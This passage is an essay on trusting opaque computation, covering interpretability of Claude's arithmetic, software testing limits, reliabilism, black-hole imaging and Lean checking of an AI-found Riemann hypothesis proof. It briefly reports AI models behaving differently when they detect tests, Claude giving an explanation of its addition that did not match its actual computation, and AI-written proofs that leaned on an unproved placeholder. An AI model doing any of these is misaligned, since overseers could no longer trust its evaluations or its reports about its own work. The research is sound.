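Children learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths instead.

One path approximated the sum. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to one for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

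To find out what these features respond to, the researchers recorded their activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Some features worked like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The feature for 6 and 9, for example, was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how Claude produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude's answer did not describe the calculation. They think Claude learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

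The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6 and Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume was from 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the entry supplies the last digit. Meta's Llama models also seem to reuse their arithmetic. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), they use ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that run in cycles.

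### Is this a mechanism?

Mechanists want an explanation to describe a system's parts, their activities and how they are organised, and interventionists want evidence that changing a part changes the outcome.

The account of addition is strongest on organisation, because it shows why two paths that are each insufficient give the right answer together. A part's role can also depend on its surroundings. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default. But when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 9 serves as an intermediate result, and Claude gives 27.

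Interventions also provide good evidence. The change from 1995 to 1998 occurred in the original model, and would be a strange coincidence if the entry had nothing to do with last digits. The activities are rather thin (features activate or suppress other features), but a mechanist can accept them as the lowest level of the explanation because only arithmetic lies below them.

The explanation is weakest in its account of the parts. The features belong to the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Where the replacement model fails to reproduce Claude's activity, they make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy, but do not explain, Claude's pattern of moving information between positions in the text. Craver would probably call the result a mechanism sketch, but the swaps suggest that it is largely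 correct about what it includes.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's behaviour can be explained this way. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Those cases show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial language model, but not that they are typical.

### Many circuits, one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests identify a single explanation. They trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

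One of the networks had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

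A single unit can have two readings. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "true", the unit computes "or", but if we count only 2, it computes "and".

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer readings, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

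Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these were toy networks, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Large models have at least a related problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompts that define a behaviour can markedly change the circuit researchers find, and proposes methods that guarantee stability.

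Some of the conflict may be less serious than it looks from the numbers. The unit that computes both "or" and "and" is counting its true inputs, and the two readings conflict only because the researchers allowed each step just two values. A working circuit with one useless connection added may also count as a new circuit. And if two separate circuits can each perform the task, the right explanation may be that the network has a backup.

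A pragmatist could also ask why an explanation has to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different things and make the same predictions. But explanations of a network can differ in ways that matter to engineers. If one account of the bank's model locates the penalty for a foreign birthplace in one layer and a rival account locates it in another, engineers would make different repairs depending on which account they accepted.

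### Translations that do too much

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation τ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched with any algorithm.

Intuitively, a powerful enough translation can itself carry out the algorithm. Suppose a layer of the bank's network still contains all of the applicant's data in scrambled form. A translation could unscramble the data, compute any quantity we like, let us swap in a different value, and rescramble everything so that the network gives the matching output. The test would succeed even though the algorithm was in the translation rather than the network.

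Philosophers of mind have faced this problem for decades. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, an early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects its states with the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet, since with a free choice of mapping even a stone might count as running a program. David Chalmers responded that the mapping must also respect the system's parts and the causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise but leaves open which mappings to allow. Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who allow only linear mappings assume that networks store information linearly, while those who allow more have no principled way to set a limit.

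Even linear translations can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Their thought experiment concerns grammar, but it works for the bank too. Suppose a value a in the bank's network is 1 for people born in the country and 0 for people born abroad, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another value, b, is the score. An auditor translates these into two new variables:

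u = a + b and w = a

The applicant's neighbour was born in the country and scores 1.6, so u = 2.6 and w = 1. Someone born abroad with the same score has u = 1.6. The auditor replaces the neighbour's u with this value and leaves w at 1. Translated back, the neighbour's score becomes b = u − w = 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the bank refuses the loan. The swap makes it look as if birthplace affects the score, even though a has no effect on anything.

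The 2026 paper calls such a variable a parasite feature and finds one in a real model. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that the model might carry the 1, as in the schoolbook method. To test this, the researchers took the "nothing to carry" value from 18 + 11 and put it into 27 + 64, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. With a linear translation, they found a variable that produced such changes. But when they deleted the two dimensions of the network's activity that the translation used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so Llama hardly needed them to add. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the researchers treat this result as strong evidence but not proof.

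They conclude that an account of a network must pass the swap test, but that passing isn't enough. Deletion is a useful second test. It would have prevented the auditor's mistake, because removing a leaves every score unchanged. Another check is whether the direction of activity that distinguishes the inputs is also the one that changes the output. The two directions aligned when the researchers examined a real grammatical skill, verb agreement with singular and plural subjects, but not in the parasitic cases.

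### Networks that may not divide

Lenhard and Winsberg's doubts about climate models may apply even more to trained networks, which nobody divided into parts to begin with. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss known failures of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features. A sparse autoencoder can duplicate a feature, split it into several, or find different features when researchers retrain it from another random starting point. It is doubtful that features which depend on the tool's starting point are parts of the network itself.

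One reply is that a useful explanation doesn't require dividing the whole system into parts. Climate scientists traced a temperature error mainly to clouds without working out everything else, and Lindsey's team changed Claude's output from 1995 to 1998 without understanding most of the model. This seems right for particular faults, but it does little to help a regulator who wants to know that the bank's model contains no other penalties.

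Another option is to train networks that do divide into parts. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that trains a network to add (1, 3, 5) correctly and also to output 14 when a chosen unit receives the value from (4, 5, 6). The developers thereby build the algorithm's structure into the network. The bank could do this with its next scoring model, but that would not explain how its present model refused our applicant.

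### Choosing between rival accounts

If several accounts pass the same tests, researchers need other grounds for preferring one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws a set of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, using the work of Thomas Kuhn and of the physicist David Deutsch, accounts based on laws, and Bayesian accounts, which concern how probable an explanation is given the evidence. The paper applies this framework to four methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and finds that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation (accounting for several observations together) and general laws.

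Unification counts in favour of the account of how Claude adds, because one table entry helps to explain sums, astronomical tables and journal citations. Simplicity is a less reliable guide. The schoolbook method is simpler to describe than two parallel paths, and Claude's own answer described it, but Claude did not get 95 that way. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a quite different account. The virtues therefore seem most useful for choosing among accounts that have already passed tests using swaps and deletions.

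*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers can help clarify the field's concepts, question its assumptions and interpret its results, though it denies that they have ready-made answers. The triviality arguments are good evidence for both points. Philosophers used them to identify the problem with unrestricted translations decades ago, but it took a mathematical proof to show that the problem affects neural networks, and experiments to show that restricting the translations doesn't fully solve it.

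By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about what the field should aim for. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims, and describe six orientations within the field. Pragmatic researchers judge their work by whether it helps with particular safety tasks, while ambitious ones want a complete account of how a network works. The engineer at the bank can be a pragmatist. If changing one feature removes the penalty for a foreign birthplace from thousands of test applications without changing the other scores, it matters little whether a rival account of the network would have passed the same tests. An economist who hopes to learn from the network why people default needs something closer to a complete account, because two rival accounts could suggest different reasons.

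## Can a result be justified when nobody can follow how it was produced?

A bank that can't follow its own system can still check whether the results are right. But almost no useful program can be tested on everything it can do before anyone relies on it, even if it contains no trained model.

### Too many paths to test

A path is one route that a run can take through a program. At a branch such as "if the score is below 1.5, refuse", a run can go either of two ways, so each branch doubles the number of paths. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real software has about one branch in every ten lines. A program of M lines with a branch every N lines has

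2^(M/N)

paths. For 1,000 lines this is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one test per second, testing them all would take trillions of times the age of the universe. The bank's 200,000 lines would have about 10⁶⁰²⁰ paths.

Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 10⁸ paths, or a program of 300 lines by their count. (A 300-line program would have 2³⁰ paths, which is nearer to 10⁹, so the limit should be about 270 lines, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.) Faster testing doesn't help much. In their follow-up, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, they imagine a test that lasts only as long as light takes to cross one metre. Testing every path of the 1,000-line program would still take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe.

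The formula overcounts, because many combinations of branches can't occur. If two lines of the bank's code both check whether the same score is below 1.5, only two of the four paths are possible. But even if only one path in a billion billion were possible, the bank's code would still have about 10⁶⁰⁰² possible paths.

Scientists usually test a sample, often of about a hundred cases, and use it to estimate the errors in the rest. Symons and Horner argue that this doesn't work for software, because standard statistics applies only if the errors behave like a random variable, and nothing about a programming language guarantees that they do. They conclude that nobody can, in general, characterise the errors of a program longer than a few hundred lines. They have a point. A bathroom scale that is accurate at 60 and 70 kilograms will be about right at 65, but a program can be right for incomes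 of 49 and 51 thousand and wrong at exactly 50, as happened when the programmer typed "more than 1.5".

They also cite a study by Les Hatton, who examined about 15 scientific programs of at least 50,000 lines each and found that their results were accurate to at most one significant digit. A program accurate only to the nearest hundred would be useless for keeping a reactor's coolant between 500 and 525 degrees. But Hatton discovered this inaccuracy without testing every path through the programs, which suggests that people can learn more about software errors than Symons and Horner allow.

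### Sampling real use

The bank doesn't care about paths that no application will ever take. It can draw applications at random from those it actually receives, run them, and count the failures. Suppose the program gives a wrong result for a fraction p of applications. The chance that n independent runs all come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if the bank sees no failures in n runs, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, provided that

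n ≈ 3/p

To support a failure rate below one in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, however many paths the software has. At 3,000 applications a month, that takes ten months.

Symons and Horner have two replies. The first is that a program may have as many relevantly different inputs as it has paths, so testing every input is no easier than testing every path. This is true, but the bank isn't trying to test every input. The second is that a sample might miss a group of cases whose errors follow no statistical law, so the tester is only assuming that statistics applies. But the errors don't seem to need to follow a statistical law, because the randomness comes from how the bank draws the applications. Each application in the pool either fails or doesn't, whatever the reason, and the 5 percent allows for the chance of an unlucky draw.

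Sampling becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. A common target for airliner flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly finds that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. However, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not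 in every case.

Even for modest targets, the formula assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong result. A clerk can recalculate a score under the toy rule, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A program that slowly fills the computer's memory may pass 30,000 short tests and then crash after ten days of continuous use.

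Testing also assumes that the test cases resemble later cases, which fails if someone is looking for inputs that fool the system. Ratti describes attacks that reduce a network's performance by changing a few pixels of an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Fraudsters could search for loan applications that a scoring model gets wrong, and testing the model on 30,000 honest applications would provide little evidence about how often the fraudsters would succeed.

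### Justification without insight

Suppose the bank has checked a sample of its model's forecasts and found few errors. Whether a credit officer who can't follow the calculation is justified in believing a forecast depends partly on what justification is. Internalists hold that a belief's justification must be something the believer can become aware of, such as evidence or reasons. Externalists hold that it can depend on facts the believer is unaware of.

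The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who counts two apples and two more is justified in believing that there are four, even without a theory of arithmetic, because counting small numbers is reliable. If the child had only guessed "four", the belief would be true but not justified.

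Durán and Formanek apply reliabilism to software and call the result computational reliabilism. In their formal statement, a person who believes a claim about the results of a reliable computer simulation because of that simulation is justified in that belief at that time. The person does not have to survey the simulation's steps, so a process can be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense and still justify belief in its results.

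The view so far applies Goldman's theory to computers, and it has an awkward consequence. Two credit officers might work at different banks, one with an excellent model and the other with a worthless one. Neither has seen a test of either model, and both believe what appears on the screen. According to Goldman's theory, the first officer is justified and the second isn't, although they have the same evidence and have been equally careless. The theory may be acceptable as an account of justification, but a regulator could not use it to decide which model to approve.

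Durán and Formanek therefore add the requirement, which Goldman rejected, that a method must itself be justified to give justified beliefs. They apply it at a second stage, when a researcher claims that a check on the computation is reliable. The researcher must give reasons for that claim, but may believe the result without following the computation. For example, some simulations of how neighbourhoods become segregated start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers actually follows a pattern, nobody should trust the results, so somebody has to check it too.

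This makes the theory more useful and also less externalist, because people must now be able to produce the reasons. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) still contrasts it with transparency, which the paper classes as internalist. But "internal" there means internal to the algorithm, whereas in the traditional dispute it means internal to the believer's point of view. A test report is outside the algorithm, but it becomes part of an officer's evidence once the officer has read it. A traditional internalist could therefore accept much of what computational reliabilists recommend.

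### Where the reliability comes from

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification (checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model) and validation (checking that the model fits the world). An engineer verifies the toy rule's program by confirming that it gives our applicant a score of 1.1. The bank validates the rule by checking whether people who score 1.1 default more often than people who score 1.6. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation a stronger source than expert opinion because they are supported by mathematics.

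The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether models with different assumptions give the same result. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations. One represented individual people in Italy and their contacts, while the other divided the map into cells joined by travel. The two gave very similar timings for the epidemic's peak, but the second showed 5 to 10 percent more of the population infected, apparently because it assumed that people mix evenly. The researchers therefore had better grounds for believing the timing of the peak than the number of infections.

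Agreement is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Engineers have sometimes relied on agreement by having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the outputs. Butler and Finelli object that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that such versions fail independently. The bank would have the same problem if it trained two models on the same past borrowers. The models could agree about a new kind of applicant simply because the training data included no such people.

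The third source is the history of the techniques that went into the program. Developers tend to drop methods that fail, so a method's survival is some evidence that it works. The fourth is the knowledge experts use to choose the model's assumptions and to judge whether a result falls in a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak on its own, since experts can be idiosyncratic, but it matters more in climate science, where there is often too little data for validation.

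They don't say how to measure what each source contributes, so two people could agree about every test and every expert's opinion and still disagree about whether the simulation is reliable enough to justify a belief.

### Extending the theory to machine learning

Durán extends the theory to trained models and sorts the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators": technical performance, such as accuracy on new data; the model's connection with established scientific knowledge; and scrutiny by a wider community. Durán also says that a reliable system tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good record alone isn't enough.

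Durán's main test case is a neural network that Wu and Zhang presented in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions, and the network classified faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with about 95 percent accuracy. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not an accident of training. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing the network's outputs, because crime is a legal and social category and the network had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

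The verdict seems right, but the reason is strange for a reliabilist. If the network had kept giving true answers about new people, its lack of theory would not have made it unreliable. It makes more sense to treat the missing theory as evidence that the success would not continue elsewhere.

A network that is 95 percent accurate could also be wrong about most of the people it flags. If it is right about 95 percent of the people in each group, it would flag about 694 of the 730 offenders in the photographs and 56 of the 1,120 others, so more than 92 percent of the people it flagged would be offenders. With the same accuracy in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are offenders, it would flag 95 offenders and 495 others. A police officer who believed every flag would be wrong about five times out of six.

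The third group of indicators can change what people are entitled to believe after a system has produced a result. In 2020, researchers used an AI search system from BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it singled out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted this and continued to study the drug. Because of the debate, their claim became narrower than "this drug helps" and better justified.

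### Reliable for whom?

A system is reliable only for some class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. This is the reference-class problem. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who therefore holds that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure it.

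Suppose the bank checks its model's forecasts for 10,000 past borrowers:

| Class | Borrowers | Correct forecasts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Salaried | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97% |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 770 | 77% |
| Self-employed, less than a year in business | 40 | 20 | 50% |

If our applicant opened a shop six months ago, every row except the second applies to her. The last row describes her best, but it covers only 40 borrowers, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. The bank could keep narrowing the class until it contained only her, and the model would then be either 100 percent or 0 percent reliable.

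Computational reliabilism doesn't determine which row the officer should use. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class whose error rate is known to differ from the wider group's and which has enough cases to measure that rate. This rule excludes the 95 percent figure for this applicant, since the bank knows the model does worse with self-employed people. The rule doesn't always settle which class to use, because people will disagree about how many cases are enough.

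Durán accepts that reliability may be local and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM had success with it in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. This disagreement shows that nobody could assume the system's American record would hold abroad, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

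Whether a result is justified depends on the question it is used to answer, as well as on the class of people it is applied to. In a study of pneumonia that Durán discusses, a network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct because it reflected how these patients fared with the care hospitals gave them. A doctor who took it as a reason to give them less care would be making a serious mistake, because the rating is reliable evidence about what will happen under existing care but poor evidence about what would happen without it.

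Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism, that errors differ in seriousness. Suppose a face-recognition program almost always identifies the right suspect but once makes the egregious mistake of picking out an innocent person. The mistake hardly changes the success rate, yet Humphreys thought it could be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán finds the challenge compelling and replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate. People can then suspend or revise their judgement of the program without giving up reliabilism.

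This reply is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because people may not know beforehand that an indicator is missing. Separating belief from action may help. A detective could be justified in believing an identification that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 and still be wrong to arrest someone on that basis alone.

### When the system or its surroundings change

Durán's clearest example of a track record that stopped applying is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number above 32,767, the largest that the software could store in the 16 bits set aside for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The software had not changed, but it had only ever been reliable for rockets that flew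 like Ariane 4.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when a medical AI system recommends a different treatment from the one the doctor would choose. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever of the two is more reliable, but the paper finds that the theory can't yet settle such conflicts. One reason for doubt is that updates change the software, so a record of reliability applies only to a particular version. If the bank retrains its model every three months, each version handles only 9,000 applications. If there are no failures among them, the bank has evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 3,000, but it has to start counting again at the next update.

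A reliabilist could reply that the process to assess is the bank's whole procedure for retraining and testing, which stays the same across versions. This is reasonable, but the bank has far fewer updates than applications to judge by. After five years of quarterly updates without a bad one, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of its updates go wrong. It would learn more by running the old and new versions on the same applications and having someone examine every case where the results differ.

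The argument from sampling fails if a system can distinguish tests from real use, because then even a large number of test runs doesn't represent real ones. Volkswagen installed conventional software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rost reports that some recent AI models also detect tests and behave differently in them. The best remedy is to check a random sample of real runs afterwards, with nothing marking them as a sample while they run. The bank can do this with loans, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a system is safe if a single failure could be a disaster.

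### Checking the checks

Durán and Formanek's second stage raises the question of where the reasons end. If a program checks the bank's system, somebody must have grounds for trusting that program too. Symons and Horner raise this problem for tools that test other software automatically, since such tools are themselves large programs. A compiler translates code into instructions that the machine can run, and Symons and Horner estimate that the part that reads the programming language C++ has at least 10⁴⁵ paths. A second tool could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

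People can test a check without understanding how it works. The bank's engineers could put 100 deliberate errors into a copy of the system and count how many the checking program finds. If it finds 98, they have evidence that it works for errors of that kind, though errors that no one thought of may still get past it. The chain can also end in something that people can observe without much software, such as whether a borrower repaid. These methods fall short of certainty, as scientists' tests of their instruments always have.

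### How astronomers came to trust a ring

In 2019, the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first image of a black hole's shadow, at the centre of the galaxy M87. Nobody could check the image against the black hole. The collaboration combines radio telescopes around the world, but these are few and far apart, so the data are sparse and noisy. Many very different images would fit the data, and imaging algorithms fill in the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

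Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, explain why astronomers nevertheless trust the main result. The astronomers used several imaging methods and varied the settings of each. A ring kept appearing, so they accepted it. The bright spots on the ring moved depending on the method and settings, so they treated the spots as artefacts. This approach, called robustness analysis, gave them different degrees of confidence in different parts of the image.

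The collaboration was less successful in modelling the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It compared complex simulations with eleven observational constraints, and no simulation satisfied all of them. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran it for longer. They couldn't tell whether the simulations left out some physics, a measurement was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Opacity did harm here because comparison with observations showed that something was wrong, but the scientists needed more insight into the simulations to find out what.

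These methods did not use machine learning, which was not yet part of the collaboration's official imaging papers when Doboszewski and Elder wrote. They propose conditions for adding it:

- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- In familiar territory, they should first test the method against established results.
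- In new territory, the method's results should agree with those of independent methods.

A case from cosmology shows why the first condition matters. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 percent. But a model trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, so there is little reason to expect it to work on the real universe.

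The last condition can be hard to meet. PRIMO, a machine learning method, produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the 2019 original. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations, which used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 results. They then applied it to the same observations used for the original image. The agreement between the rings in the two images is therefore not fully independent evidence, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on the finer details of PRIMO's image.

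Doboszewski and Elder are more comfortable with a project that searched for asteroid trails in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, researchers trained a classifier on the volunteers' work, and the classifier found 2,487 more candidates in the full archive. The researchers examined these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the classifier's opacity doesn't undermine judgements of its reliability. But almost a third of its candidates went unconfirmed, so someone who believed the classifier alone would often have been wrong. The reliable process was the classifier together with the people who checked its results.

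Doboszewski and Elder also point out that mistakes about black holes are unlikely to hurt anyone. They see good reasons to prefer readable models in criminal justice, where people may have a right to know the reasons for decisions about them. A loan applicant could also demand reasons, and a model's good track record wouldn't provide them.

The bank can at least apply their third condition, that a method should first be shown to agree with established results. It has no such results for the people it refuses, but it could get some by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose the model forecasts that 20 percent of applicants who score between 1.0 and 1.2 would default. If the bank lent to 400 of them, it would expect about 80 defaults. Anything from 64 to 96 would be consistent with the forecast, while 30 would show that the bank had been refusing many people who would have repaid. The bank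 would lose money on some of these loans, but without them it can only extrapolate from the people it accepts to the people it refuses.

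## How can a proof too long to read be trusted?

The bank can test its program on 30,000 applications and still not know how the program would treat the next unusual one. A mathematical proof can cover every possible application. But a proof about a large program may be too long for anyone to read, so people have to decide whether to believe it without reading it.

### An old argument about unread proofs

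Philosophers began to argue about this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them, because there was too much to check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always understood a proof as something a person can survey from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. He thought that people who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment and had changed their concept of proof.

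In the same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the hope of proving programs correct. They argued that published proofs often contain mistakes, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs don't go through this social process, because they are so long and tedious that hardly anyone wants to read them.

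In 1988 James Fetzer raised an objection that applies even to a proof everyone has read. The proof is about an abstract program, but the bank's program runs on a physical machine, where a chip can overheat or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Only experience can show how often such faults happen.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, day and night, would take more than five years.

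Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

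Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs in Lean. A person or an AI model may find the proof by any method, but the finished version must break down into steps that each follow one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The kernel is part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the check to be reliable. Claude is not part of it, because a working kernel would have rejected the proof if Claude had made a mistake anywhere, even in line nine million.

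Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four the day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. This was easy to answer without relying on Alpöge's wording, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it.

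The next check is whether the code compiles, that is, whether Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they got identical copies of the finished proof. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, needed 52 hours on a 20-core machine to compile the 175,187 files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds an easily forgotten check, whether the file with the main theorem is among those compiled.

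Buzzard also asks whether the code proves the right statement. In an archive this large, the familiar name "RiemannHypothesis" could refer to something trivial. So volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib, and two different programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement.

The last question is whether the proof is valid. The volunteers exported it as plain data, so that malicious code hidden in the archive could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Sutherland (2026) logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported file takes up 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, at first gave no verdict because it could not handle one kind of definition in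 the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to use Lean's placeholder for assuming a result and proving it later. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an audit of 44 AI-written proofs that had compiled rejected 19 because they relied on this placeholder.

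One critic, Nielsen, read part of the archive, starting from the final theorem and working down. Nielsen found that a condition which was supposed to express something about geometry was defined as "true", and concluded that the archive proved only a tautology. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof can include a trivial truth such as 2 = 2 and still be a proof. Among the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends, Schiller detected none that unpacked the empty condition to extract information from it. Nielsen read the archive as one would read a paper, where an empty condition usually means that the author has made a mistake. In a proof that a kernel has checked, it may just be a leftover.

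On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in 26 working days, though probably without understanding much of it.

Tymoczko was right that belief in a proof like this rests partly on observing machines. But belief in a long conventional proof also rests on the observation that its readers found no mistake. This proof went through a social process too, in which dozens of people worked on the statement, the compilation and the checkers but spent hardly any time on the 17 million lines.

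### Two checkers, two flaws

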